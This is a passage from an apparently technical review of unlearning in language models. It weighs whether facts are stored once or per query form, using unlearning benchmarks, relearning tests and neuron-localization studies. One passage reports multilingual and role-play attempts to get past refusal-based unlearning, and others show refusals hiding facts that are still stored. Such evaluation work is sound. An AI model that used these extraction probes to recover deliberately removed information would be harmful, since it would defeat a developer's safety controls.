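| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| True or false | 67.3 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6 | 17.6 | 32.8 |

The true-or-false row is suspicious because a model that had forgotten a claim should get about half of the new statements wrong, not none. In the study's worked example, one of the two statements about a claim is true and the other is false. If the first set contained the true statements, training the model not to answer "True" would teach it to answer "False", which is correct for every statement in the second set. The row would then show a change in the model's answering habits and little about what it knows.

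Carry-over is also weak when measured by loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, which does not depend on the model's final choice. For computer science, the study found that unlearning raised the loss by 2.89 on trained questions and 0.57 on untrained ones. The rises were 7.84 and 0.36 for medicine, and 3.53 and 0.15 for retracted papers. Weakening a fact could leave multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged, but one would expect it to raise the loss on untrained questions by more than this.

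These results suggest that training mostly changed the model's responses to particular questions. That could fit Chen and colleagues' version of the copies account, in which even rewordings can draw on different neurons. It could also fit a shared store with narrow exceptions in how the fact is read out. But an account with one copy for multiple choice and another for true-or-false judgements predicts high carry-over here, if training reached those copies at all.

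Training on the second set gave less consistent results. Exact-match accuracy fell by 15.9 points on the untrained questions and by only 5.6 points on the trained ones. But the study's count of errors by form, which may come from another run, shows 45 errors on the untrained questions and 104 on the trained ones, out of 536 each.

Forgetting carried over in some runs on Llama. After NPO with a retain term on the medical claims, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 26.7 per cent on the trained set and from 56.5 to 15.4 per cent on the other set. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell, from 64.8 to 47.3 per cent, even though accuracy on the retained questions rose. The retain term rewards right answers to the retained questions, so higher accuracy on them is poor evidence that the forgetting was selective. Controls should use facts that played no part in the training.

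All four forms also state or imply the possible answers. Even the fill-in-the-blank items give two options in brackets, so the main experiment compares kinds of recognition and does not test recall. A smaller test of recall used 50 open questions about computer science claims. After unlearning with gradient difference, the average loss on the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Training on recognition thus affected recall, and the two accounts disagree most about whether forgetting carries over in this direction. Weakening a single stored fact would raise the loss in this way. However, the study asked no open questions about retained claims, so the rise could also reflect a general decline in the model's writing.

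Papers whose claims the model got wrong in both sets tended to have fewer citations than papers affected only in the trained set. The study uses citations as a rough measure of how deeply the original training embedded a claim, and suggests that the model represents well-known claims more redundantly. But a claim stored only once would also be harder to dislodge if it were stored strongly.

### Rewordings, refusals and answers in the prompt

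In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of prompt on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose details a model first learns through fine-tuning. Their method, also called Cascade, lowers the answer's probability and penalises internal activity associated with the forget set. For each of 400 facts, they used the original question, a paraphrase, three indirect prompts such as "Tell me about" the author, three prompts with clues, and three that explicitly demanded the answer. They measured exact recovery of the answer, and partial recovery as the proportion of the answer's words that appeared in order in the reply.

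Before unlearning, exact recovery averaged 9.27 per cent and partial recovery averaged 0.445 over the five kinds of prompt. Cascade reduced these to 0.10 per cent and 0.043. NPO reduced exact recovery to zero and partial recovery to 0.268. A control model that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.304 on partial recovery, because a plausible wrong answer repeats some of the right answer's words. Yu and colleagues read NPO's remaining partial recovery as information that the exact measure misses, but it is no higher than a model without that information would score. Cascade's score is far below the control's, which means its replies no longer resembled ordinary attempts at an answer.

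The five prompts differ less than their names suggest, even though low recovery across all of them looks like a uniform row of the matrix. Every prompt that demands the answer contains the full original question. Two of the three clue prompts remove the last quarter of the question and ask the model to fill in those words, not the answer. None of the prompts offers options or asks whether a statement is true. Both main accounts would therefore predict high carry-over across the five prompts.

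A prompt can also reveal the answer. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the original question asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei, and the indirect prompt is "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa". A reply that only repeated the name could count as recovery. Multiple-choice items have a milder form of this problem, because the model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options.

Refusals cause the opposite error. Yu and colleagues trained a comparison model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. Its replies had a word overlap of only 0.034 with the right answers, so by that measure it had forgotten them. But it still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 before training and 0.12 for the control model that had never seen them. A tester who looked only at replies would fill the matrix with ones even though the facts were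 largely intact. Counting refusals separately and measuring the probability of the right answer both help to avoid this error.

### Training on several forms and testing another

A developer can train on several query forms at once and test a form left out of the training. Let $T$ be the set of trained forms and $\ell_r$ the loss for form $r$. On the shared-representation account, training minimises

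$$\sum_{r \in T} \ell_r\big(g_r(z_f)\big)$$

If the fact is stored once, every term in the sum contains $z_f$, while each readout $g_r$ appears in only one. Adding query forms therefore increases the pressure to change the shared fact relative to the pressure on any single readout, so the omitted form should show more forgetting. If each form has its own copy, the sum contains $z_{f,r}$ only for the trained forms, so adding forms should have little effect on the omitted form's copy beyond side effects.

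A gain on the omitted form would be evidence against fully separate copies, unless that form uses the same copy as one of the added forms. The absence of a gain is weaker evidence, because training can still satisfy every term by changing the readouts one by one. A fair comparison would change only the variety of forms and keep the amount of training and the retain data fixed.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ran an experiment close to this one. They unlearned 25 facts about the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A direct question names the disaster and asks for a fact, such as how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question says that a shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming it. They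 trained on direct questions in one set of runs and on direct and reverse questions in another, but never on indirect ones. They scored strictly, counting a fact as known if the model revealed it in answer to any of 15 versions of a question.

The table shows how many of the 25 facts the model still revealed. The first number in each cell is from training on direct questions only, and the second is from training on both direct and reverse questions. JensUn trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' refinement of JensUn. PDU limits how much the retain loss may rise. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction.

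| Method | Direct questions | Revealed by indirect but not direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| NPO | 4 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 23 → 0 |
| PDU | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 23 → 6 |
| RMU | 1 → 2 | 19 → 15 | 25 → 24 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

In the four methods where indirect questions revealed additional facts, they revealed fewer after reverse questions were added, as the shared-representation account predicts. In three of the four, though, the improvement was only one to three facts. The second set of runs also changed the retain data by adding other facts about the shuttle, questions with the same wording about unrelated subjects, and questions using the word "Challenger" in other senses. Any of these could have altered where in the model the forgetting occurred, so the improvement can't be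 credited to the reverse questions alone.

Indirect questions are also a mild change of form, because the model must work out which disaster the question means but then produces the same answer as for a direct question. Carry-over between direct and indirect questions would also follow from the operation-based version of the copies account. Multiple-choice questions, which were omitted, would distinguish the accounts better.

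After NPO and PDU training on direct questions alone, forgetting carried over to most indirect questions, but reverse questions still revealed 23 of the 25 facts. Both accounts are compatible with this leak, as they are with the one-directional edits of Meng and colleagues.

RMU's failure has a more specific explanation. Peleg and colleagues found that when RMU was trained on direct questions alone, it disrupted the model at every capitalised "Challenger" but not at the same word in lower case. Indirect questions omit the name, so they don't trigger the disruption and the model answers. The model still stored those facts, and the training had blocked access to them through the name.

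Before unlearning, the model answered 44 per cent of questions on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. After training on direct questions alone, four of the six methods reduced this to zero. They included JensUn and JensUn++, whose forgetting had carried over completely to indirect questions. This suggests that these four methods damaged the model's knowledge of the shuttle as a whole, or made it refuse any question about the shuttle, more than they removed 25 particular facts.

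When Peleg and colleagues used the fuller training data to unlearn four topics in succession, JensUn++ was more selective on the same model. On average, direct and indirect questions revealed 3 per cent of the facts, down from 74 per cent, and reverse questions revealed none. Accuracy on the closest retained facts fell only from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent. Prompts in French and Spanish, role-play and other attempts to get round the refusals recovered nothing more. This is good evidence of selective forgetting across those forms of open question. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, so the model may have learned to recognise the topics and refuse while still storing the answers.

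### Relearning as a test for what remains

Further training can show whether a refusal hides a stored fact. The tester makes the model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on some of them, and asks about the rest. If the remaining facts return even though the retraining data contain no information about them, the model must still have stored something about them.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this explicitly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so that retraining on some would not teach the answers to the rest. For facts that models had learned in their original training, retraining on one part recovered 88 per cent of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the rest. They also warned that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is, which is a reason for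 caution about results on TOFU's invented authors.

The test needs a control because retraining can improve performance by teaching the model how to answer the questions, or which answers are common. A model that never learned the facts should go through the same retraining, and only recovery beyond its score counts as evidence that the unlearned model still stored the facts.

Peleg and colleagues used a gentler version, retraining their unlearned models on the retained data alone. In the runs that unlearned all four topics at once, each of three models revealed the fewest forgotten facts after retraining if it had been unlearned with JensUn++. They had first trained each model to give the refusal it naturally uses for unknown facts, but more of the forgotten knowledge came back after retraining. Adding "Unfortunately," to the start of the refusal reduced the recovery. A single word is unlikely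 to determine whether training erases 25 facts about a disaster. It could more easily affect how consistently the model keeps refusing after retraining, in which case low recovery is weak evidence of deletion.

The runs that unlearned the topics one after another provide another check. Unlearning a later topic could bring back an earlier one, because it trains the model on different data. With JensUn++ on Llama, after all four topics had been unlearned, the model still revealed none of the facts from the first three, though it revealed 12 per cent of those from the fourth. However, each later stage also trained the model to refuse, so it may have strengthened the refusals that a relearning test is supposed to remove.

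Even a clear recovery after retraining does not show whether the model stores one copy of a fact or several. Retraining may restore access to a single shared fact by undoing a change in the readout or a learned refusal. If unlearning had blocked several copies at a common later step, removing that block would restore them all. Retraining might also strengthen weakened traces, whether the model has one for each fact or one for each query form.

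A tester could learn something more by retraining the model on half of the forgotten facts as open questions, then testing the other half as open questions, gap-fill items and multiple-choice items. If the facts in the second half returned only in open questions, the retraining would have repaired something specific to that form, either its readout or its copies of the facts. If they returned in every form, the retraining would have removed an obstacle common to all forms, which could exist whether the model has one store or several.

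## Finding which neurons and attention heads each query form needs

Retraining doesn't settle how many copies of a fact a model stores, so researchers can also examine the model before any unlearning. They can use localization, which means identifying the neurons, attention heads or layers on which recall of a fact depends, and compare the results for different query forms. If two forms rely on one stored fact, they should need some of the same components, and switching those off should make both fail.

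### Neurons for each wording

The earlier of two main tests compares rewordings of a single statement. Chen and colleagues based it on "knowledge neurons", which *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced as MLP neurons with a strong influence on the probability of the right answer. Let $x_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$, $\bar{x}_n$ its normal value on a prompt, and $P(x_n)$ the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation $x_n$. The neuron's score is

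$$\text{Attr}(n) = \bar{x}_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{x}_n)}{\partial x_n}\, d\alpha$$

Chen and colleagues raise a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and add up the estimated changes in probability. Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons. The 2021 study found about four for each fact, and suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average.

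If only this neuron varies, the integral equals $P(\bar{x}_n) - P(0)$, which is the effect of switching off the neuron alone. Like any single ablation, the score can therefore miss a neuron that has a substitute.

Chen and colleagues scored neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, using a dataset called ParaRel that words each relation in several ways. "Somalia is located in" is one of its incomplete statements. For each fact, they calculated a consistency score:

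$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons located for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons located for at least one wording}}$$

They classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. Three localization methods all gave this label to the same 77 per cent of facts in LLaMA3-8b, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7b and 42 per cent in GPT-2. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored only 0.03 on average. This is their main statistical evidence that the relevant neurons depend on the query.

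A low consistency score can conceal a good deal of sharing, however. Suppose a fact has $k$ wordings, and a proportion $s$ of the neurons located for each wording is common to all of them, while the rest are unique to that wording. Then

$$CS = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

ParaRel has about nine wordings for each relation. With $k = 9$, a fact whose wordings share half their neurons would score 0.1, the threshold for inconsistency. Even with a score of 0.03, about 22 per cent of each wording's neurons could be common to all nine. Every neuron that appears in only one wording lowers the score, and more wordings bring more such neurons.

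### Why two wordings might share few neurons

Some of the neurons that appear only once may be errors. Chen and colleagues accept that localization error lowers overlap, so they count neurons shared by any two wordings instead of requiring all wordings to share them. They also point to the agreement between their three methods, but all three are variants of integrated gradients and could make similar errors.

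Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such errors can matter. They studied circuits, which are sets of connections between components that matter for a behaviour, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks included making a verb agree with its noun and choosing a year later than a given one. Resampling the prompts alone produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Rewording them gave an average of 0.80, although the agreement task was not reworded. One combination of analysis settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09.

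These figures do not transfer directly to neurons for single facts, but they do show that Chen and colleagues' test needs a baseline for how much two attempts to locate neurons for the same wording overlap. Without that baseline, a low score for two different wordings is hard to interpret.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a more stable scoring method and uses it to find a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can use different circuits for the same task when the template changes.

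But a model does not need a stored fact about a particular subject to choose between "is" and "are" after "the books on the table". So wording can change the circuit even when there is no fact to duplicate. Low overlap between the circuits for a fact might likewise come from how the model processes each sentence.

The neurons may not store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the same localization technique on grammar and found two neurons that express singular and plural. Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as plural determiners less probable. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested 20 factual prompts and found that many of the same neurons scored highly on nearly every one, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage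 points, whereas switching off neurons that store the fact should lower it. The test was small and covered only one layer, but it shows that a high-scoring neuron can influence an answer without storing it.

The original study of knowledge neurons contains a similar warning. Most of the neurons it found were in the topmost layers, whereas lookup is usually thought to happen in the early and middle layers. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, out of about four per fact. Those shared neurons may have more to do with the relation than with either fact.

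Redundancy could also lower overlap. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact. If either of two neurons can supply an answer, small differences in wording might determine which one scores higher. Two wordings would then appear to use different stores, even though each store could answer both.

### Erasing one wording's neurons

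Chen and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. The effect on other wordings differed between consistent and inconsistent facts, whereas it should have been about equal if low overlap came only from irrelevant neurons in the sets. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8b. A rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, indicates general damage.

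| Facts and erased neurons | Failure on the chosen wording | Failure on other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, chosen wording's neurons | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, chosen wording's neurons | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent, all wordings' neurons | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent, all wordings' neurons | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
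| Inconsistent, neurons active across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

*Failure is one minus accuracy after the erasure.*

If the model had answered every wording correctly beforehand, the carry-over from the chosen wording to the others would be 0.12 for inconsistent facts and 1.07 for consistent ones. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b showed the same contrast, and their carry-over for inconsistent facts was 0.18 and 0.31. The neurons the model needs therefore vary with the wording, at least for some facts.

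They are not complete copies, though. After the erasure, LLaMA3-8b still answered the chosen wording correctly about two-thirds of the time, so it must have had another source for the answer. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact made the other wordings fail more often, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers, so the result could reflect general damage more than the removal of several copies.

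The last row is the most informative for choosing between the accounts. Chen and colleagues selected neurons with high average scores across wordings and penalised those whose scores varied. Erasing these neurons made the model fail on other wordings of inconsistent facts at a rate of 0.30, the same as for consistent facts, with little damage elsewhere. They present this as a practical success for their view that which neurons matter depends on the query, but it also shows that supposedly inconsistent facts depend on some neurons that many wordings share, as the mixed account predicts. Since every wording contributed to the selection, the same result on new wordings would be stronger evidence.

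Chen and colleagues also tested their claim that attention selects the neurons. When they suppressed the positions that received the most attention, the neurons located for that query became much less active, while those for other wordings barely changed. However, any neuron that responds to a prompt should become less active if attention stops delivering the prompt's content to it, so the result would look much the same whether attention was selecting one of several copies of the fact or supplying input to a single shared copy.

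### Searching for components that only one form needs

Elhelo and colleagues study larger changes of form more directly. They search for a set of neurons and attention heads whose removal harms recall of one fact under one form and nothing else, rather than scoring neurons separately. To do this, they train a binary mask that switches each neuron and head on or off, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

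Suppose the fact is that the official language of France is French, and the query form is an open question. The goal of the search is to find a set of components $S$ that meets four conditions, each with its own term in the loss.

The *necessity* term makes the question fail when $S$ is off. Let $P(f,r)$ be the probability that the normal model gives to the first token of the right answer, and $P_{-S}(f,r)$ the probability with $S$ off. Let $\tau_r$ be the guessing level, which is 0 for an open question, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. The term is

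$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \big(P_{-S}(f,r) - \tau_r\big)^2$$

For recognition forms, an extra term raises the probability of the wrong options. This favors masks that change the answer but leave the model able to handle the format.

The *sufficiency* term tests whether $S$ can supply the answer when the prompt no longer identifies the country. The model first reads the normal question, and the tester saves the activations of $S$. The model then reads the question with "France" replaced by placeholder letters, and the tester patches the saved activations into this run. If $P_{+S}$ is the resulting probability of "French", the term is

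$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \big(P_{+S}(f,r) - P(f,r)\big)^2$$

The *specificity* term penalises effects on anything else. Switching off $S$ should leave the model able to answer open questions about other countries, and to answer other forms of question about France:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{f' \neq f}\big(P_{-S}(f',r) - P(f',r)\big)^2 + \sum_{r' \neq r}\big(P_{-S}(f,r') - P(f,r')\big)^2$$

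A matching pair of penalties raises the loss if patching in the activations of $S$ restores other facts, or this fact under other forms. Finally, the *sparsity* term penalises the proportion of neurons and heads that the mask selects, which pushes the search towards small sets. The total loss is the sum of the first three terms plus ten times the sparsity term.

For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues trained one mask per form, in random order. They did not let a new mask use components that an earlier mask had selected, so the final sets could not overlap. They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. They also held back a quarter of the other facts from training to check that the damage was specific.

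They did this in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series, for the official languages of 22 countries. Switching off the components for a fact and form reduced accuracy on that combination by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the form. It changed accuracy on the same fact under other forms, and on other facts under the same form, by at most 8 per cent. Patching the components' activations into the prompts with placeholders recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. They found a similar pattern with four other kinds of fact and in three other models.

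This is much stronger evidence for form-specific parts than the overlap scores, because it measures the effect of each set on other forms. It rules out the simple version of the shared-representation account, in which every form uses the store in the same way and each readout works the same way for every fact.

### How the search could miss a shared store

Elhelo and colleagues designed the search to find separable components, so finding them does not show that the forms share no components. If the open-question mask included a neuron that every form needs, switching that neuron off would harm the other forms, and the specificity term would penalize this. The search therefore tends to leave out even important shared components.

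A simple example shows how much it could leave out. Suppose that ten neurons contribute to a fact and the model answers correctly if their contributions total at least 7. Six of them contribute 1 each to both an open question and a multiple-choice item. Another two contribute 2 each to the open question only, and the last two contribute 2 each to the multiple-choice item only, so both totals are 10. Removing the open-question pair lowers that total to 6, so the model fails the open question but still answers the multiple-choice item. Removing the other pair has the reverse effect. Each pair is necessary for only one form, yet the six shared neurons, which are in neither pair, supply 60 per cent of each total.

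The sufficiency test would reject these sets, because two neurons that together contribute 4 could not restore an answer that needs 7. The test is therefore important, but it has its own weakness in where the patched information comes from.

Elhelo and colleagues first replied to the concern about the search by noting that their results hold on wordings and facts not used in mask training. This is a good reply to the charge that the masks merely fit particular prompts. But the forms used to test specificity were the same ones that the training had penalised. A harder test would be to withhold a whole form, such as translation, from training and check that it survives too.

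They also trained masks without the ban on overlap, and the sets were still almost separate. For the same fact, the neurons found for different forms had an average overlap of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers. Elhelo and colleagues interpret this as a very small shared core and largely separate parts. However, the specificity penalty appears to have remained in place, so training still discouraged shared components. The 0.05 overlap is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of how much the forms share.

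A more neutral method would train each mask for one form alone and measure the effect on other forms afterwards. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with small networks that performed two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$. They trained a mask to keep only the weights that the first addition needed, without rewarding or penalising its effect on the second. Removing those weights cut accuracy on the first addition from 100 per cent to 20 per cent in a feedforward network and 2 per cent in a recurrent one. Accuracy on the second was still 94 and 100 per cent respectively, so the networks had learned the same operation twice.

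This makes separate copies more plausible, because a network can evidently duplicate something it could have reused. But the two additions had separate input and output units, and Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. An open question and a multiple-choice item about France both name the country and differ mainly in their output, which might favour a shared lookup with separate later stages.

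The study also doesn't compare two masks trained separately for the same fact and form. If these also had an overlap of around 0.05, the low overlap between forms would be weak evidence that the forms differ, because the search could find many different sets that work even for a single form. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how many sets encode a fact, within a form or across forms. They also studied only facts that the models answered reliably under every form, so less familiar facts may behave differently.

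### Storage and readout

A component needed for only one fact in one query form could still be part of the readout. Elhelo and colleagues reply that such a readout already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion holds whether the component stores the fact or reads it out. They are right that this cannot be the general readout in the shared-representation account. But a component could identify a fact without storing its answer. For example, it could respond to France in open questions and strengthen whatever language the model had already looked up, without containing any information about French.

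The prompts are a reason to suspect later stages. In the published examples, the open question and the multiple-choice item appear to have the same text up to the end of the question, and the multiple-choice item then lists its options. If so, every activation at the country's name must be the same in both forms, because the model has not yet read the options. Whatever the model looks up at that position is therefore also the same.

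When the tester switches off the components located for multiple choice, the model does badly on the multiple-choice item but still answers the open question, so the fact must still be available for the open question. If the model looks up the fact at the country's name, as the standard picture holds, the same information is still available there for the multiple-choice item. The located components must then matter mainly for what happens after the lookup. They could still contain a separate copy of the fact, but the model would have to use it when reading the options rather than at the name.

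Components located for open questions are harder to interpret, because slightly weakening a shared fact could make recall fail while recognition survives, but not the reverse. The multiple-choice masks are therefore better evidence of components specific to one query form, but they are also the most likely to involve later stages.

Components can pass the sufficiency test without storing the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a neuron that depends on an earlier attention head and on the words "Nobel" and "Peace". The head and the words are necessary when the model runs normally, but restoring the neuron alone restores the model's behaviour because its saved activation already reflects their effects. Similarly, a component located for France may be active because earlier layers have retrieved "French". Patching in its activation would then bring back the answer without showing where the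 model stores it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that other pathways may be just as sufficient as the one a researcher has found. Elhelo and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that recovering performance does not mean a set of components fully encodes the fact, because others outside the mask may also contribute.

Some located components may just produce the answer word under a particular query form. Facts with the same answer can test for this, but each country in the capitals dataset has a different capital, so a component that helped the model write "Paris" in answer to any open question would look specific to France. Official languages are a better control because several countries share a language. But an average loss of up to 8 per cent on other facts could mean that about one country in twelve failed completely. Reporting results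 separately for countries with the same language would show whether the damage was concentrated among them.

The larger Gemma-2-27B model gives slight evidence for sharing. Its masks were highly specific, since switching off the components they selected changed results elsewhere by at most 2 per cent. But on official languages, patching in the components located for gap-fill questions also recovered 45 per cent of the accuracy lost on open questions. Both forms require the same word as the answer, so the components might contain a shared part of the fact or a shared way of producing the answer.

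### Degrees of entanglement

Elhelo and colleagues calculate an entanglement score for each mask, and they do not claim that every form is equally separate. The score is the average of three quantities: the share of the target accuracy that survives, the change on other facts under the same form, and the change on the same fact under other forms. A score of 0 means that switching off the components removes all accuracy above chance on the target and affects nothing else.

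The average across 15 model-dataset combinations was 0.21 for recognition forms and 0.11 for generation forms. True-or-false items scored 0.25 and two-option items where the task is to pick the wrong answer scored 0.24, but ordinary multiple choice scored only 0.15, close to the 0.13 for gap-fill questions. The difference between recognition and generation therefore comes mostly from the two-option forms.

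A high score does not necessarily mean that much is shared. If a mask removed 40 per cent of the target accuracy and affected nothing else, its score would be 0.20, because the remaining 60 per cent has a weight of one third. Such a result might mean that the search avoided important shared components, or that it found a poor set.

The published formula may also exaggerate the scores for two-option forms. It first rescales accuracy so that 0 represents guessing and 1 represents a perfect score, then compares the distances from 0 before and after the ablation, ignoring their signs. If accuracy on a true-or-false fact fell from 100 per cent to zero, the rescaled value would go from 1 to −1. Both are the same distance from 0, so the formula would record no loss and give a score of at least 0.33. Generation forms are unaffected because their guessing level is zero. The effect on the averages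 depends on how often accuracy fell below chance, but it works in the same direction as the reported difference.

Facts about which instrument a person plays had the highest average score in two of the three models, at 0.25 and 0.23, while all the other averages in those two models were between 0.13 and 0.17. This may be because many musicians share an answer such as "piano" or "guitar", so a component tied to the answer word would be harder to remove without harming other facts. Other differences between the datasets could also matter, including how well the models know the facts.

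### Switching off components while the model reasons

Elhelo and colleagues next asked what happens when the model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning). They expected the reasoning to use components that other query forms use. If so, it should help the model recover when the components for the current form are turned off, but make the model more vulnerable when those for another form are turned off.

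They found both effects. For questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the components for the form being asked reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when it answered directly and by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. They then switched off the components for other forms and recorded the most damaging result for each fact. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent, but accuracy after reasoning fell by 11 to 31 per cent.

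The recovery shows that the located components were not the model's only way of producing the answer. A model that fails to answer a question directly may therefore still leak the fact if it can reason first. But the recovery doesn't show that the answer came from a copy stored for another query form. If the located components were part of the readout for direct answers, reasoning could recover the same shared fact through other components.

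A simpler possible explanation for the greater vulnerability of reasoning is its length. A direct answer depends on very little generated text, whereas the reasoning could run to 200 tokens, and the components stayed off throughout. If the ablation created even a 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal error at each token, about 18 per cent of answers would fail within 100 tokens. Small disturbances could accumulate like this even if the components contained no copy of the fact.

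Choosing the most damaging ablation for each fact enlarges such effects. If each of four ablations independently caused a failure in 5 per cent of cases, the worst of the four would fail in about 19 per cent. Elhelo and colleagues applied the same rule to direct answers, so the rule cannot explain the difference on its own, but it would magnify any greater instability in longer answers. They also plotted the effect on other facts, which is a useful check for general damage to reasoning but would not detect a slight weakness in one fact that grew as the model mentioned that fact repeatedly.

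A better control would have the model write an equally long passage on an unrelated subject before answering, with the same components turned off. If accuracy fell as much as it did after reasoning, length would be the likely cause. If accuracy fell only when the model reasoned about the landmark, the result would support the view that reasoning uses components that other query forms also use.

### A transplant to separate storage from readout

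Elhelo and colleagues switched components off at every position in the prompt, so we can't tell from their results at what stage each component matters. Copying the country's internal representation from one run to another could show this. The tester would ask for France's official language with the open-question components off, so that the model failed, and save the vector at "France" from the end of the lookup stage. The tester would then insert this vector into an intact model reading the same question with a placeholder instead of the country.

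If the intact model answered "French", the model that supplied the vector must have looked up the fact without the switched-off components, so those components would belong to the readout. If it did not, they would probably contribute to the lookup itself. The experiment needs a control in which the vector comes from a model with nothing switched off. If that vector also failed to produce the answer, the model must look up at least part of the fact at a later position, and the tester would have to transplant states from there.

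Finding that the components contribute to the lookup would not by itself establish that the model stores separate copies. The tester should also paste the damaged vector into prompts of other forms that require the model to produce the answer, such as fill-in-the-blank prompts. If the model fails on those too, that would suggest that the forms share what the components supply. If it still answers correctly, that would be better evidence of a form-specific store, because a fact that was merely weakened should cause similar trouble for both forms.

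The same procedure could test an unlearned model. If a model had stopped answering open questions about Stephen King's year of birth, the tester could paste that model's vector for King into the original model. An answer of 1947 would mean that the unlearning had left the lookup intact and changed a later stage. Since unlearning may change how the model represents people in general, the tester would first need to check that vectors for other authors still work when pasted the same way.

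## Erasing a fact where the model looks it up

If the vector for King in an unlearned model still led to 1947, the unlearning would have missed the lookup stage. A developer can target that stage by training only the lookup layers. If different query forms share the same lookup, training those layers on one form should remove the fact for all of them, while training only the readout should leave it available through the other forms. If each form has its own copy of the fact, either kind of training should remove it only for the trained form.

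### Choosing the layers to train

Guo and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Their probes for the athlete's sport became much more accurate over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they trained only the MLPs in those layers. They left out the attention heads, although some heads after layer 2 also affected the probes' results.

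Such probes don't suit CounterFact, a dataset of assorted facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories. For these facts they used path patching, a kind of activation patching that alters the signal from one component to another without changing the first component's other connections. They first found the heads and MLPs that act directly on the model's output, and treated these as the readout. Then they altered the signal from each MLP to the readout, and selected the MLPs where this most changed the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

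They compared these choices with causal tracing, the restoration method of Meng and colleagues, and attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching. Both methods measure only a component's effect on the answer, so a readout component can score highly even if it stores nothing. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60 per cent of the parameters in the readout MLPs but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs, so using it comes close to training the readout alone. Causal tracing selected more evenly, with 30 per cent of the readout parameters and 36 per cent of the lookup parameters.

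### From completions to multiple choice

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player, using only the completion prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". They then tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions that listed four sports.

| Parameters trained | Completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
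| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All parameters | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of figures are for the basketball players.*

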